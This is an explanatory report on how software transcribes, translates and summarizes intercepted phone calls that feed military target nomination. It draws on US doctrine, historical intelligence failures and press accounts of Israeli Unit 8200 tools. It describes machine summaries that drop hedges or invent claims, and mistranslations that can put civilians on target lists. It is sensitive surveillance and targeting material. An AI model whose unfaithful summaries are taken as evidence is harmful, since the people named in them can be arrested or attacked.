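# Machine-generated summaries of intercepted conversations in target nomination

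## From an intercepted call to a nominated target

An intercept summary is a short account of what people said in a phone call or voice message that an intelligence service captured without their consent. Linguists wrote these summaries for most of the history of wiretapping, but software can now produce them too. One program transcribes the recording, another translates the transcript, and a third condenses the translation into a few lines. The analysts who propose targets for attack read those lines, often without knowing the language of the call. Militaries call the formal proposal and its supporting intelligence a target nomination.

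Intercepted calls are a form of signals intelligence, which the US National Security Agency's page *Signals Intelligence* defines as intelligence "derived from electronic signals and systems used by foreign targets". The definition also covers signals from radars and weapons systems, but conversations, unlike those signals, require a person or machine to understand a language.

### From recording to text

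In an invented call, a man on a bad line tells his brother in Spanish, *Oí que a lo mejor viene el jueves con la bomba, si abren el camino.* A careful English translation would be "I heard that maybe he's coming on Thursday with the pump, if they open the road." The Spanish presents ordinary difficulties. The verb *viene* has no stated subject, so the visitor could be a woman, and *bomba* means both "pump" and "bomb".

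A collection system captures the signal and stores the recording, called the source audio, with the two phone numbers, the time and perhaps the locations. No one has listened to it yet. The recording already lacks anything the brothers said face to face that morning, and everything they both know about the visitor and have no need to mention.

The next step is selection, and calls that are not selected stay on a disk, unheard. Equipment can pick out calls by number or place, and linguists can sample them by ear. Linguists using the manual method "scanned" dozens to hundreds of items a day and found nothing useful in most of them, according to an internal newsletter article by a Spanish linguist that later leaked (NSA, 2003).

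If this call passes, a speech recognition program transcribes it. The program cuts the sound into slices of a few hundredths of a second, measures the energy at each pitch in each slice, and looks for the sequence of words that best fits the whole. It has learned what fits from many hours of recordings paired with transcripts. The fit depends on both the sound and what people usually say, and the worse the line, the more it depends on what people usually say. Because the program outputs the most likely words, it will often produce words where a human listener would give up. It may attach a confidence score to each word, but the next program often receives only the words. The transcript mostly omits tone, laughter and hesitation.

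Machine translation works from the transcript. The program writes the English sentence a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each piece according to its probability given the Spanish sentence and the English so far. It learned those probabilities largely from texts that exist in both languages. The program sometimes has to choose between meanings when the Spanish is ambiguous, such as "he" or "she" as the subject of *viene*, or "pump" or "bomb" for *bomba*. The translation doesn't show the reader that the Spanish had more than one possible meaning.

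A language model then writes the summary. The model has been trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word, and then trained further to follow instructions. Given the translated call and a request to summarize it in two sentences, it generates a likely answer word by word, and can use words that appear nowhere in the transcript. Unless the designers add a checking step, nothing compares the summary with the transcript or the recording. A summary is meant to leave out details such as greetings, but it sometimes also leaves out a "maybe" or an "if".

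Engineers call this arrangement a cascade because each program runs on the output of the one before. A direct model turns speech in one language into text in another, or into a summary, without producing a transcript. This removes one step where errors can enter, but it also means there is no transcript that a person could check for errors.

Linguists shorten recordings too, and they have their own vocabulary for it. NSA's *Trade Jargon* (2003), from the same newsletter, separates transcription (writing down what a speaker said, in the original language) from translation, and defines a "gist" as a summary in English of what was said. It also lists the marks by which transcribers record doubt. "A%" after a word means that the transcriber is positive about it, "B%" that the transcriber thinks this is the word, and "C%" that it sounds like this but remains uncertain. "XG" stands for an unknown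 number of garbled words. Here is the invented call in each form, with a machine summary at its worst:

| Text | The call in that form | What its reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim transcript | *Oí que a lo mejor viene el jueves(B%) con la bomba, si abren el camino.* | Tone, pace, background noise |
| Full translation | "I heard that maybe he's coming on Thursday(B%) with the pump, if they open the road." | Also the open subject of *viene* and the two senses of *bomba* |
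| Linguist's gist | "Caller has heard that a man may bring the water pump on Thursday if the road opens." | Also the speaker's own wording and the doubt about "Thursday" |
| Bad machine summary | "A man will deliver a bomb on Thursday." | Also the hearsay, the "maybe" and the condition |

A linguist who writes a gist has heard the call, though a machine summary can be as good as the gist and a tired linguist can write something as bad as the last row. Under the procedure that the NSA linguist described, a senior linguist checked the text, and the reporters who wrote it up did their own checking with the linguists who had worked on the original items, so a reader with doubts had somebody to ask. In the article's best example, a translation announced that a bomb was about to explode, but the "bomb" was a water pump (the Spanish word presumably explains the mistake). The writer had an interest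 in advertising linguists and gave no figures on how often the procedure worked. An archived NSA recruiting page, *Language Analysis*, likewise promised applicants that they would be "the first person to determine the relevance" of what the agency collected, working from the original speech or writing, whereas in a cascade the first person to judge relevance may be reading English.

### From text to target list

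This section follows the American process for the remaining steps because the United States has published it in unusual detail. Other armed forces divide the work differently, and wartime practice may differ from doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander is considering for possible action. NATO's *AJP-3.9* uses a wider definition that includes areas and groups of people, and it records an American reservation on this point.

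If an analyst connects the summary with a man the service already watches, and the staff identify him as a potential target, they should open an electronic target folder on him. This is a set of linked web pages for intelligence, planning and legal material. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) lists the folder's contents, which include the target's significance, his function, the expected result of engaging him, concerns about collateral damage, and the sources. A person is a target because of his function, and a single line from an intercept can weigh heavily in judging it, since bringing bombs is a function for the enemy in a way that bringing pumps usually isn't.

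The folder can include the recording, since the standards list audio files among the things it can display. The standards also require staff to include reporting from outside the formal, numbered series, so that reviewers can see all the intelligence behind the target. But including the audio doesn't ensure that a reviewer will listen to it, and a reviewer who doesn't understand the language would gain little by listening.

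American doctrine uses the word "nomination" at two points, the first of which is when development of a target begins. When the target's folder meets an intermediate standard, the target moves to a candidate list, and intelligence agencies may then vet it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that commanders should reserve vetting for targets at high risk of mischaracterization, because vetting every target would strain the agencies, and that the agencies' answers do not restrict a commander's authority to attack. A validation board or similar body then checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises throughout, but works from documents and depends on the folder's account of what the targeted person does.

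The second nomination comes after validation, when a component of the force, such as the air component, proposes the target for attack in a set period. The joint force commander approves the resulting list in order of priority. Staff also condense the folder into "target briefs" for the planners. By this point the brother's sentence may have gone through speech recognition, translation, summary, a statement of function and a brief, and only the speech recognition used the audio.

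All of this describes planned targets. The same questions get much less time for targets of opportunity, which usually arise within the current 24 hours. An intercept alone should not normally be enough to nominate a target. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, argues that an analyst should support a machine-made identification with other kinds of intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources, unless its certainty is close to 100% "and hopefully even then".

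### Four uses that reports run together

News coverage of "AI in targeting" often treats as one thing several uses that fail in different ways.

Keyword search finds calls whose machine transcripts contain a given word, without interpreting what the speaker meant. If the speech recognizer transcribes *bomba* as another word, the search misses the call, and if it transcribes another word as *bomba*, the search returns the wrong call. A linguist who opens a wrong call can discover the error by listening to it.

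Scoring programs combine signs such as contacts, movements and perhaps words from calls into a number that estimates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. That number may not be based on any particular sentence from a call.

A summary of a single call reports what a speaker said in particular sentences. Someone who has the recording and understands the language can check whether the summary is accurate.

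A chatbot that searches many intercepts retrieves passages that seem relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. The model may treat two men who share a name as one person, and the retrieval step may miss a call that contradicts the others. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* reports that the CIA plans "AI coworkers" to help analysts draft and edit judgments and triage material, though the article does not link them to intercepts.

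The summary of a single call is the central case for judging whether a text can stand in for a recording, because the two can be compared directly. Search and scoring also matter because they can determine which calls get a summary. A summary can then feed a score or seem to confirm one, and a chatbot that works from summaries inherits their mistakes without the means to detect them. Evidence about these other uses does not easily apply to summaries. RUSI repeats a press claim that an Israeli system named Lavender misidentified about 10% of people, but even if that figure is accurate, it measures errors about people, not errors in summaries.

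### Why militaries want the software

Officials give two reasons, volume and speed. Volume is the older one. NSA's *Now You're Speaking My Language* (2004), another internal article, reported more than 2,300 language missions worldwide and put 85% of them at a skill level where the analyst must read and listen "between the lines". The agency had too few such analysts. In a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article on the Iran war, republished by Mint, American officers said that human analysts can examine at most 4% of the intelligence material typically collected. The officers are unnamed and the figure covers images and radar as well as calls, so it is more an impression of scale than a measurement. In the same article, Colonel Yishai Kohn of Israel's defense ministry said that many possible missions "simply never happened because the manpower didn't exist". According to the article, AI can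 now pick out and summarize relevant conversations from intercepts.

Buyouts and early retirements have since made the shortage worse in the United States by reducing the number of experienced analysts, as Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* notes.

Greg Ryckman of the Defense Intelligence Agency said in August 2026 that autonomous systems are leaving less time to process intelligence before someone has to act on it, while targeting for long-range weapons still needs accurate assessments, ExecutiveGov reported. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the NSA's cybersecurity chief as saying that AI will do tasks that take days or weeks "much faster". The French admiral Pierre Vandier, who runs NATO's digital transformation, told the Journal that the "number of targets you can nominate through AI is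 just skyrocketing."

Without machine summaries, nobody would ever learn what most intercepted calls contained, and one of those calls may include a warning of an attack. That is a fair argument for using them, but a wrong summary can add false evidence to someone's folder, which can't happen if the call goes unheard.

Officials answer that people will check. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, says of AI models in GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* that "we want access to all models". ExecutiveGov reports him saying that their output "will always require that human to double-, triple-check". He was speaking of compliance with the law, not of whether a summary matches its recording. Checking the match takes someone who knows the language roughly as long as the call lasts. Doing that for every summary would bring back the shortage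 of linguists, but if people check only the summaries that look important, no one will check one that wrongly looks harmless.

There is no public information on how well the NSA's own tools perform. The inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense Department finished a joint evaluation of AI in signals intelligence in October 2022, but neither had released any of it by March 2024, when the ACLU requested records on the subject (ACLU, 2024).

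### What was said, what the text says, what is true

The brother said he had heard that someone might come. What he said, what a text reports him as saying, and whether someone comes on Thursday are separate facts. A summary can misreport what he said and still turn out to be right about whether someone comes.

A summary is faithful if its source supports everything it states. Researchers call a statement that the source does not support an unsupported claim, or more loosely a hallucination. "A man will deliver a bomb" is an unsupported claim even if a man did arrive with a bomb, because the call gave no good reason to believe it. "The caller has heard that a man may bring a pump" could be faithful and still useless, because the rumor was false or because the brothers suspected a wiretap and were saying what they wanted the listeners to hear.

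Analysts mostly use other intelligence to check whether something is true, and that check can miss a bad summary. Suppose a drone films the road on Thursday and shows a man unloading a heavy metal cylinder at the house. An analyst who has read "bomb" in the summary will count the footage as a second source, even though an analyst who had read "pump" would see a pump in the same footage.

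## Historical cases: what human translators and analysts got wrong or never heard

On the night of 4 August 1964, the crews of two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, off North Vietnam, mistook radar contacts for torpedo boats and opened fire. An intelligence station had warned them, based on an intercept, that the North Vietnamese might be about to attack. Pilots overhead could see the destroyers' wakes but no boats. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam within hours, and Congress soon passed a resolution that he treated as permission for a much larger war.

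In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a study he wrote as an NSA historian, Robert Hanyok concluded that no attack took place in the Gulf of Tonkin on 4 August 1964. He had reviewed 122 reports, translations and other products based on intercepted North Vietnamese messages. The messages were sent in cipher by Morse code, so nobody misheard a voice. But people still had to translate them, decide which ones mattered and condense them, as software now does with phone calls.

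Historians and investigators closely studied this case and the next two because so much went wrong. Their findings show how errors enter a text and why nobody stops them. But nobody has published a matching count of the translations that were fine, so the findings can't show how often such errors happen or whether a machine would do better.

### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

Three North Vietnamese torpedo boats had attacked the destroyer *Maddox* on 2 August, and the Americans had damaged them. Two days later a Marine listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, picked up the first part of a message about some of the same boats, but nobody captured the rest. The Marines translated it as an order to prepare for military operations that night. *Hanh quan*, the phrase they translated as "military operations", can also mean a long march or movement, which for a boat could simply be a voyage. The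 message didn't include a target, so the Marines inferred one and sent a Critic, the most urgent kind of alert. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two American ships, didn't know that they had inferred the target.

Navy linguists at San Miguel, in the Philippines, translated the same message as an instruction about fuel. They apparently marked two garbled groups in the middle. They titled their report "Replenishment of DRV naval vessel" (the DRV was North Vietnam) and gave it a priority two levels below the Marines' alert. The report went out about two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting. At almost the moment the ships opened fire, the Marines at Phu Bai in effect corrected their own alert by reporting that a tug was towing the torpedo boats home for repair. According to Hanyok, the NSA should then have cautioned everyone who had received the alert, but it did not.

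By the afternoon in Washington, Herrick was reporting doubts about most of the battle, and the administration wanted proof. The NSA then issued a translation that looked like a North Vietnamese report on the fighting. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and the Joint Chiefs settled on five pieces of evidence for an attack, and two of the five came from this one document. Hanyok compared it, and the summaries that followed, with what the field stations had originally sent:

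| Earlier wording | Later wording | Who changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Naval action "possibly against Desoto mission" (the destroyers' patrol) | Information "indicating attack", which is "imminent" | Captain Herrick, passing the alert on |
| "We sacrificed two comrades" | "We sacrificed two ships" | NSA headquarters, in its translation |
| "When ((you)) meet the enemy T333 must mobilize" | "Khoai had met the enemy" | NSA headquarters, in a summary |
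| Two single-propeller aircraft | "Two bombers" | NSA headquarters, in a summary |

Changing "comrades" to "ships" turned two casualties into two sunken boats, which seemed to confirm the destroyer crews' claims. The casualties were probably from 2 August. The sentence about Khoai, probably the torpedo squadron's commander, was originally an instruction for a possible future clash but became a report that a clash had happened.

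The supposed battle report had other faults that a reader in Washington could not have spotted. The North Vietnamese filed the message about an hour after the destroyers opened fire, while the shooting was still going on, so it could hardly describe the outcome. The NSA translation left out the filing time. Its readers could see when the NSA had released it, which was well after the battle, and took the message for an account of the finished battle. Somebody at the NSA had also added text from a separate transmission with its own North Vietnamese serial number, in which the sender was probably describing American flares and star shells seen from a distance.

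Fewer than ten people staffed the crisis cell, in shifts of twelve to sixteen hours, and some of the linguists were barely a year or two out of language school. The analysts weren't sure which day's fighting the message was about, and chose 4 August because the intercept time matched, a decision Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss". Over the next few days, the NSA's summaries left out the required source notes. Its October 1964 chronology used six of the 59 products relevant to the supposed attack, and all six suggested aggression. The agency later used that chronology to answer congressional inquiries. Hanyok thinks the staff believed in the attack and explained away whatever contradicted it, and he doesn't think fatigue explains these later reports.

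Louis Giles, the NSA's policy director, replied in *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), published by the agency. He accepted that there had been no attack and found the argument about the merged messages convincing, but he denied that anyone had skewed the intelligence. The NSA had sent its reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and others, he wrote, and McNamara testified in 1968 that the intercepts were not the deciding factor. Giles's best point is that Johnson knew about the disputed word. The president recalled in his memoirs that experts had told him the phrase could mean two boats or two men. The doubt therefore reached at least the president, but anyone who had only the translation read "ships".

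The two men also disagreed about why nobody can now check the Vietnamese. Giles pointed out that NSA rules allowed staff to destroy raw intercepts after issuing a final report. Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, answered that the missing items were San Miguel's own numbered translation and the supplements containing the decrypted Vietnamese, not raw intercepts, and that no other numbered reports from the episode had vanished. He also quoted a December 1967 memorandum in which the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that the original traffic was stored at Fort Holabird in Baltimore. If that is right, then for at least three years after the air strikes an official with access could have checked whether the original said "comrades" or "ships". Hanyok, working decades later, had only English texts to compare.

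### Colin Powell's tape, 2003

Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003 that Iraq was hiding banned weapons from inspectors, and he played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers as evidence. In one of them, according to the State Department's *Remarks to the United Nations Security Council* (2003), an officer at Republican Guard headquarters gave instructions to an officer in the field on 30 January. They discussed an inspection of ammunition and the possibility that some of it was forbidden.

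Powell then read out, in English, that headquarters had sent a message "to clean out all of the areas, the scrap areas, the abandoned areas". He continued, "Make sure there is nothing there." Powell told the Council that this was part of a system of hiding things. In the State Department's own translation, as quoted in The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018), the officer says only that headquarters sent a message "to inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas". That translation does not contain the order to make sure nothing was there.

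Bob Woodward wrote in *Plan of Attack*, quoted by The Intercept, that Powell had decided to add his personal interpretation of the intercepts to the script he was rehearsing. The linguists had therefore done their job. Powell changed the meaning afterwards, so a more accurate translator, human or machine, would not have prevented it.

*Lie After Lie* is a polemic that treats the added words as deliberate fabrication. The two wordings show that Powell went beyond the translation, but not what the Iraqi officer meant. The same article quotes a later CIA report that Iraqi commanders had formed committees, in the days before the call, to ensure that their units "retained no evidence of old WMD". That could describe men complying with the inspectors or men removing evidence before a visit, and the word "inspect" fits either.

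Anyone in the chamber who knew Arabic could compare the tape with Powell's English. Most people outside it relied on the English, and some got that secondhand. In These Times' *The Proof Is in the Padding* describes how a widely mailed summary by the magazine *Slate* mixed Powell's remarks about another tape with what the officers had said on it. Powell had used the phrase "horrible agents" when explaining that tape. No Iraqi officer had said it, but a reader of the summary would have thought one had.

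Before the speech, State Department analysts argued against using a different intercept in the section on nuclear weapons, calling the intercept "taken out of context" and "highly misleading", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq*. The analysts had no power to decide what the secretary would say.

### The convoy in Uruzgan, 2010

Seven years later, a similar loss of meaning over a few hours of radio communication ended in an air strike. On 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops were carrying out an operation in the village of Khod, in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, while a Predator drone crew at an air base in Nevada watched three vehicles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), which draws on the Army investigation by Major General Timothy McHale,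 intercepted communications described insurgents gathering to attack the troops. The ground commander came to believe that the vehicles were bringing the insurgents reinforcements.

Everyone in the vehicles hit by the 2010 U.S. strike in Uruzgan was a civilian. The passengers included men hoping to find work in Iran, students returning to university, and families traveling to medical appointments, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

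Image analysts at another base were watching the same video and reported children. The crew's transcript, later made public, shows how that report weakened. One of the crew asked why the analysts hadn't said "possible" child, and complained that they were quicker to call out children than rifles. The crew then reported two possible children to the air controller on the ground, who relayed their reports to the commander. When the controller asked about their age, the crew suggested about twelve, more like adolescents. The controller replied that a boy of that age with a weapon was just as dangerous. McHale found that the crew led the commander to believe that the vehicles held only armed insurgents. In his summary, quoted in Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, he wrote that they had "ignored or downplayed" signs of civilians.

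| What observers saw | What the crew and controller called it | What the commander believed |
|---|---|---|
| Two children near the vehicles | "Possible" children, then adolescents | Only armed insurgents |

No single step was an outright invention. "Adolescent" is a reasonable description of a twelve-year-old, and "possible" is a fair word for a blurred figure on video. But the crew insisted on more doubt about reports of children than about reports of weapons, and each change moved the description in the same direction. A check that compared each message only with the one before it might have passed every step. The crew and the image analysts could go back to the video, but the commander was relying on what the controller told him.

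The mistake was to connect the intercepted conversations with these three vehicles. The translations may well have been correct. Insurgents may have been gathering somewhere in the area, and an accurate summary would have included that.

### Recordings that nobody processed in time

In each of these cases, somebody listened to the intercept or read it. Failing to translate a call at all leaves less evidence, because historians have no bad translation to find.

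In the best-known example, the NSA intercepted two messages on 10 September 2001 in which people with suspected terrorist links suggested that something significant would happen the next day. Linguists translated them on 12 September. Michael Hayden, the agency's director at the time, told Congress in 2002 that the messages contained no time, place or method and no mention of aircraft. Translating them on the 10th therefore probably would not have stopped the attacks. But it would have given analysts a few hours to compare the messages with their other intelligence, and nobody can say what they would have concluded.

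The Federal Bureau of Investigation had the same problem on a larger scale. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2004 that the bureau had more than 120,000 hours of unreviewed audio in languages associated mainly with counterterrorism. Some of its recording systems were also short of storage and could automatically delete older recordings, even if no one had heard them. A 2009 audit found that the bureau had not reviewed about a quarter of the 4.8 million hours of counterterrorism and counterintelligence audio it had collected since 2003. These figures don't measure how many of the recordings mattered. Many will have been routine family conversations or empty line noise, but the bureau couldn't know that without some way of going through them.

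This is the strongest argument for automation, because without a machine summary nobody opens the file, and it may be erased when the disk fills up. Even a program that often gets the meaning of calls wrong could be useful if it picked out a few hundred for linguists to hear. Software also doesn't get tired, whereas the staff of the 1964 crisis cell presumably did by the fourteenth hour of a shift.

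Early warning can also save lives. The NSA alerted American forces about twelve hours before the real attack on 2 August 1964, and Giles thinks this quite likely kept a destroyer from being sunk. In the NSA article, he also defends the mistaken alert of 4 August, arguing that most commanders would rather have a mistaken warning than none. That defense is reasonable when the person who receives the warning can turn the ship away or put the crew on watch, but much weaker when the warning becomes evidence for an attack, as it did in Washington that afternoon.

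Using software only to choose what linguists hear avoids part of this difficulty, but calls that wrongly look harmless still go unheard. San Miguel's linguists had the better translation on 4 August, but they sent it only after the Marines' alarm had caused harm, because a message about refueling didn't seem urgent. A program that ranks calls by how threatening their summaries look would also put the refueling message behind the alarm.

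## What has been reported about Israeli processing of Arabic intercepts

The most detailed public accounts of software doing linguists' work on phone calls come from Israel. Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, intercepts calls in Gaza and the West Bank. Most of the callers speak Palestinian dialects of Arabic, and software now turns some of their calls into Hebrew text.

Nearly everything known about Israeli processing of Arabic intercepts comes from journalists. Sarah Fathallah makes the same observation in *Captive Voices*, a study of Israeli voice surveillance described in Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *استعمار الأصوات*. She relied mostly on press investigations, testimony from former officials and human rights reports, because official documents reveal little. Many of the journalists' sources are anonymous, partly because it is a crime in Israel to describe military technology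 without government approval. An honest witness can establish that something happened, but even many witnesses wouldn't provide an error rate, because people rarely contact a reporter about a translation that was fine.

### A payment or a grenade launcher

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported an Israeli intelligence officer's account of a translation error. An Arabic word can mean either "payment" or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade, and translation software once used the wrong meaning. A person checking the translation missed the error at first. The officer caught it, but said he was there only by chance.

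By his account, nothing more happened, but people who had talked about payments could have ended up on target lists. So the software had presumably turned a payment into part of a weapon, as in the invented call where a pump became a bomb. The article doesn't print the Arabic word. *Qabda* would fit, since it means a grip and comes from a verb that can also mean to collect money, but that is a guess.

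The officer also claimed more broadly that he had seen targeting mistakes result from software mistranslating Arabic into Hebrew. The article describes only the payment error, which somebody caught in time. The other mistakes could have been wrong names on a list or attacks on the wrong people, but the article does not specify.

The error was in a translation, and nobody in the story mentions a summary. But a program summarizing that translation would have worked from the mistaken word "launcher", and would probably have cut the surrounding talk about money that might have made a careful reader suspicious.

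An officer, apparently the same one, described a second near miss. The only incriminating item attached to several people's profiles was a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals". It listed at least 1,000 students from an exam list for one area of Gaza. The officer said the system had misidentified the students as potential militants, and they could have been wrongly flagged if he had not noticed.

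This was a document, not a phone call, and may not have involved a mistranslation. It matters here because an item in the files could apparently count as evidence against someone before anyone who read Arabic had opened it. In this case, a glance at the spreadsheet would probably have cleared the matter up.

Both stories depend on one man's memory, and in both he is the person who caught the error. That doesn't make him unreliable, but he can only describe the errors he noticed.

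### Who checks the Hebrew

The Israeli military told the Associated Press (AP) that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any phone conversation translated from Arabic and any intelligence used to identify a target. A shorter version of the AP's article, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), says more loosely that a person who knows Arabic "is supposed to check translations".

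Neither version explains what the reviewer compares the Hebrew with, which determines the errors the reviewer can catch. A reviewer who reads the Arabic transcript can catch a wrong choice between "payment" and "grip", but not a speech-recognition error, because the transcript already contains the wrong word. Catching both kinds of error requires listening to the call. A reviewer who reads only the Hebrew will miss any error that still leaves the text plausible.

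In the payment case, someone was checking the translation, so the rule seems to have been in force when the error got past the first check. A second Arabic speaker did catch it, as the military could fairly point out, but only by chance, and the rule as stated requires only one reviewer.

According to the article, the entry for an intercepted call in a person's profile shows when the call took place and the names and numbers of the people on it. Listening to the original audio or seeing a translated transcript takes "an extra step". Users are better placed than Hanyok was when he looked for the original Vietnamese from the Gulf of Tonkin, because the recording apparently still exists and is linked to the entry. How long the extra step takes and how often anyone takes it are not public. Experiments on reviewers are a better guide than testimony to what people do when checking takes extra effort.

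In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call and the Guardian, reported that commanders can now read raw intelligence in Hebrew without knowing Arabic or waiting for Unit 8200's language centers to provide it. Commanders who don't know Arabic may be unable to check the Hebrew against the original. Intelligence sources said that commanders in the West Bank use this material to choose people to arrest, and one source described a division commander who "wants 100 arrests per month in his area".

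This seems to contradict the review rule, unless the rule applies only to intelligence used for attacks. In that case, commanders could be reading unreviewed translations for arrests without breaking it. But the wording given to the Associated Press seems to cover any translated call, and it is hard to see how the army could have enough Arabic speakers to review every one.

The same intelligence sources considered the number of arrests a more pressing problem than the accuracy of the models. Several said that a vague suspicion is often enough to put a Palestinian in administrative detention, which is six months in prison without charge or trial and can be extended by the army. Two sources said the software finds people who express anger at the occupation, so even an accurate translation of an angry remark could get someone arrested.

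### Dialect, slang and watermelons

According to +972 Magazine, Unit 8200 already uses small language models to classify material, transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and search it for keywords. These steps make up most of a cascade, but not the final summary. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the army also does some of this work on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, where it transcribes and translates phone calls, texts and audio messages. He uses Azure to find, for example, a conversation between two people inside a 50-page document, or people giving each other directions. The army can then compare the results with its own targeting systems.

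Internal Microsoft data supports part of his account. It shows that the Israeli military heavily used transcription and translation tools and OpenAI's models after October 2023, but it doesn't identify which OpenAI models. The article also warns that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program, sometimes invents text. This is a reasonable concern about such programs, but the article contains no evidence that the Israeli military used Whisper on intercepts.

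Dialect is a known weakness. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an Israeli officer who presented himself as the leader of Unit 8200's project to build a large language model, told a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024 that existing models could handle only standard Arabic. That is the language of news and formal writing, and people don't use it in phone calls with family. Military intelligence therefore decided to train its own model on what he called "the dialects that hate us".

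Three security sources confirmed to +972 Magazine and its partners that the model exists. One source put its training material at 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from surveillance. Ordinary calls are valuable for training because so little spoken Arabic has been written down online. A source gave the example of a caller telling somebody to come outside because he is waiting by the school. Such a call has no intelligence value but helps train a model on how people talk.

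Officers would ask this model about a particular person and get answers drawn from many sources. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project during their reserve duty, said an officer could ask whether two people had ever met. He also warned that such models' answers often make no sense. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024. It is unclear from the +972 Magazine investigation whether the army has deployed it, and nobody has publicly established that analysts use it to nominate targets. In April 2025, The New York Times also reported on an Israeli Arabic-language chatbot, possibly the same system.

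A better dialect model should make fewer mistakes like the payment error, and the army deserves some credit for spotting the problem. But the army has not published any test of whether the new model fixed it.

People who worked with the older tools described problems with them. In late 2024 the Washington Post reported, citing two former senior military leaders, that an internal audit had found inaccuracies in some of the AI systems the army used for Arabic, which failed to understand important slang words and phrases. Two people also told the Post of an audit, perhaps the same one, that found a language-processing program less accurate than a human officer would have been. The article gives no error figures. It also doesn't date either audit, so the tools may have improved or gone out of use since.

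One person familiar with the work described a problem to the Post that is harder to fix. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the software couldn't distinguish the code from talk about fruit. "Watermelon" is a correct translation in both cases, so checking it against the recording would not find a mistake. Flagging every use of the word would have given analysts too much to review. With a thousand intercepted conversations a day, the person asked, "do I really want to hear about every watermelon in Gaza?" A linguist who had listened to the same caller for months might have known which meaning he intended.

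The Post reported that Unit 8200 has fewer Arabic specialists than it used to. Three people said the unit cut them as it reorganized around engineering under Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021. One of them said engineers and other technical staff made up 60% of the unit by October 2023, twice as many as a decade before. In a book he wrote before taking over, Sariel concluded that AI and related technologies could replace 80% of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years. A rule that an Arabic speaker must review translations works only if the army has enough Arabic speakers, and nobody has published how many reviewers it has.

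### How much checking a target received

Reports about Lavender, the Israeli program that scores people, also describe how carefully soldiers checked its output. An intelligence officer who used it told the Associated Press that a person's score draws on intercepted phone calls and other information, such as family ties. A mistranslated call could therefore raise someone's score, but no source has described this happening.

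In April 2024 +972 Magazine published the first detailed account of Lavender, based on accounts from six intelligence officers. Longreads (2024) quotes a passage in which one of them said that soldiers would normally spend about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. Early in the war the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind the targets Lavender selected.

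The Washington Post reported a much wider range, from three minutes to five hours, for vetting a target recommended by Lavender or by the Gospel, another targeting system. The twenty-second figure and this range may describe different steps, since authorizing an attack is separate from assembling the case for one, and practice may have varied between units. Twenty seconds is too short to hear most phone calls, and three minutes would be enough for one short call if the analyst did nothing else. But both reports concern checks on people whom a program had scored, not the time an Arabic-speaking officer spends on a translation.

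The Post reported that the army also relaxed the rules on supporting evidence. Analysts originally needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a Lavender prediction, and two people familiar with the matter said that the army reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without any such confirmation. Another person familiar with the work accepted the lower standard, saying "they cut the work in half - which is okay, because it's war." He complained that soldiers sometimes skipped the work entirely, and his complaint is easier to believe because he defends part of what the army did.

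A second piece of evidence from another source can save somebody from a bad translation, but an analyst who needs only one piece may never find the contradiction. The Post also reported that senior commanders weren't told in their reports whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, though an individual analyst could double-click a prediction to see the information behind it. "I'm not even sure the person preparing the report knew the difference," a former senior official said. Captain Herrick similarly didn't know in 1964 that the Marines had inferred the target in their warning.

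The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account of Lavender. In a written response to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Part of the disagreement may be about wording, because a database can also hold a score. The IDF and the witnesses could also both be telling the truth, because the witnesses were describing what some analysts did, which may differ from what the directives required.

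### The stored calls

A reviewer can check a translation against the recording only if the recording has been kept. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that Unit 8200 had moved audio of millions of Palestinian calls to Azure. Before that, the unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. Several Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". If each call lasted only one minute, a person would need about 17,000 hours to listen to the calls from a single hour.

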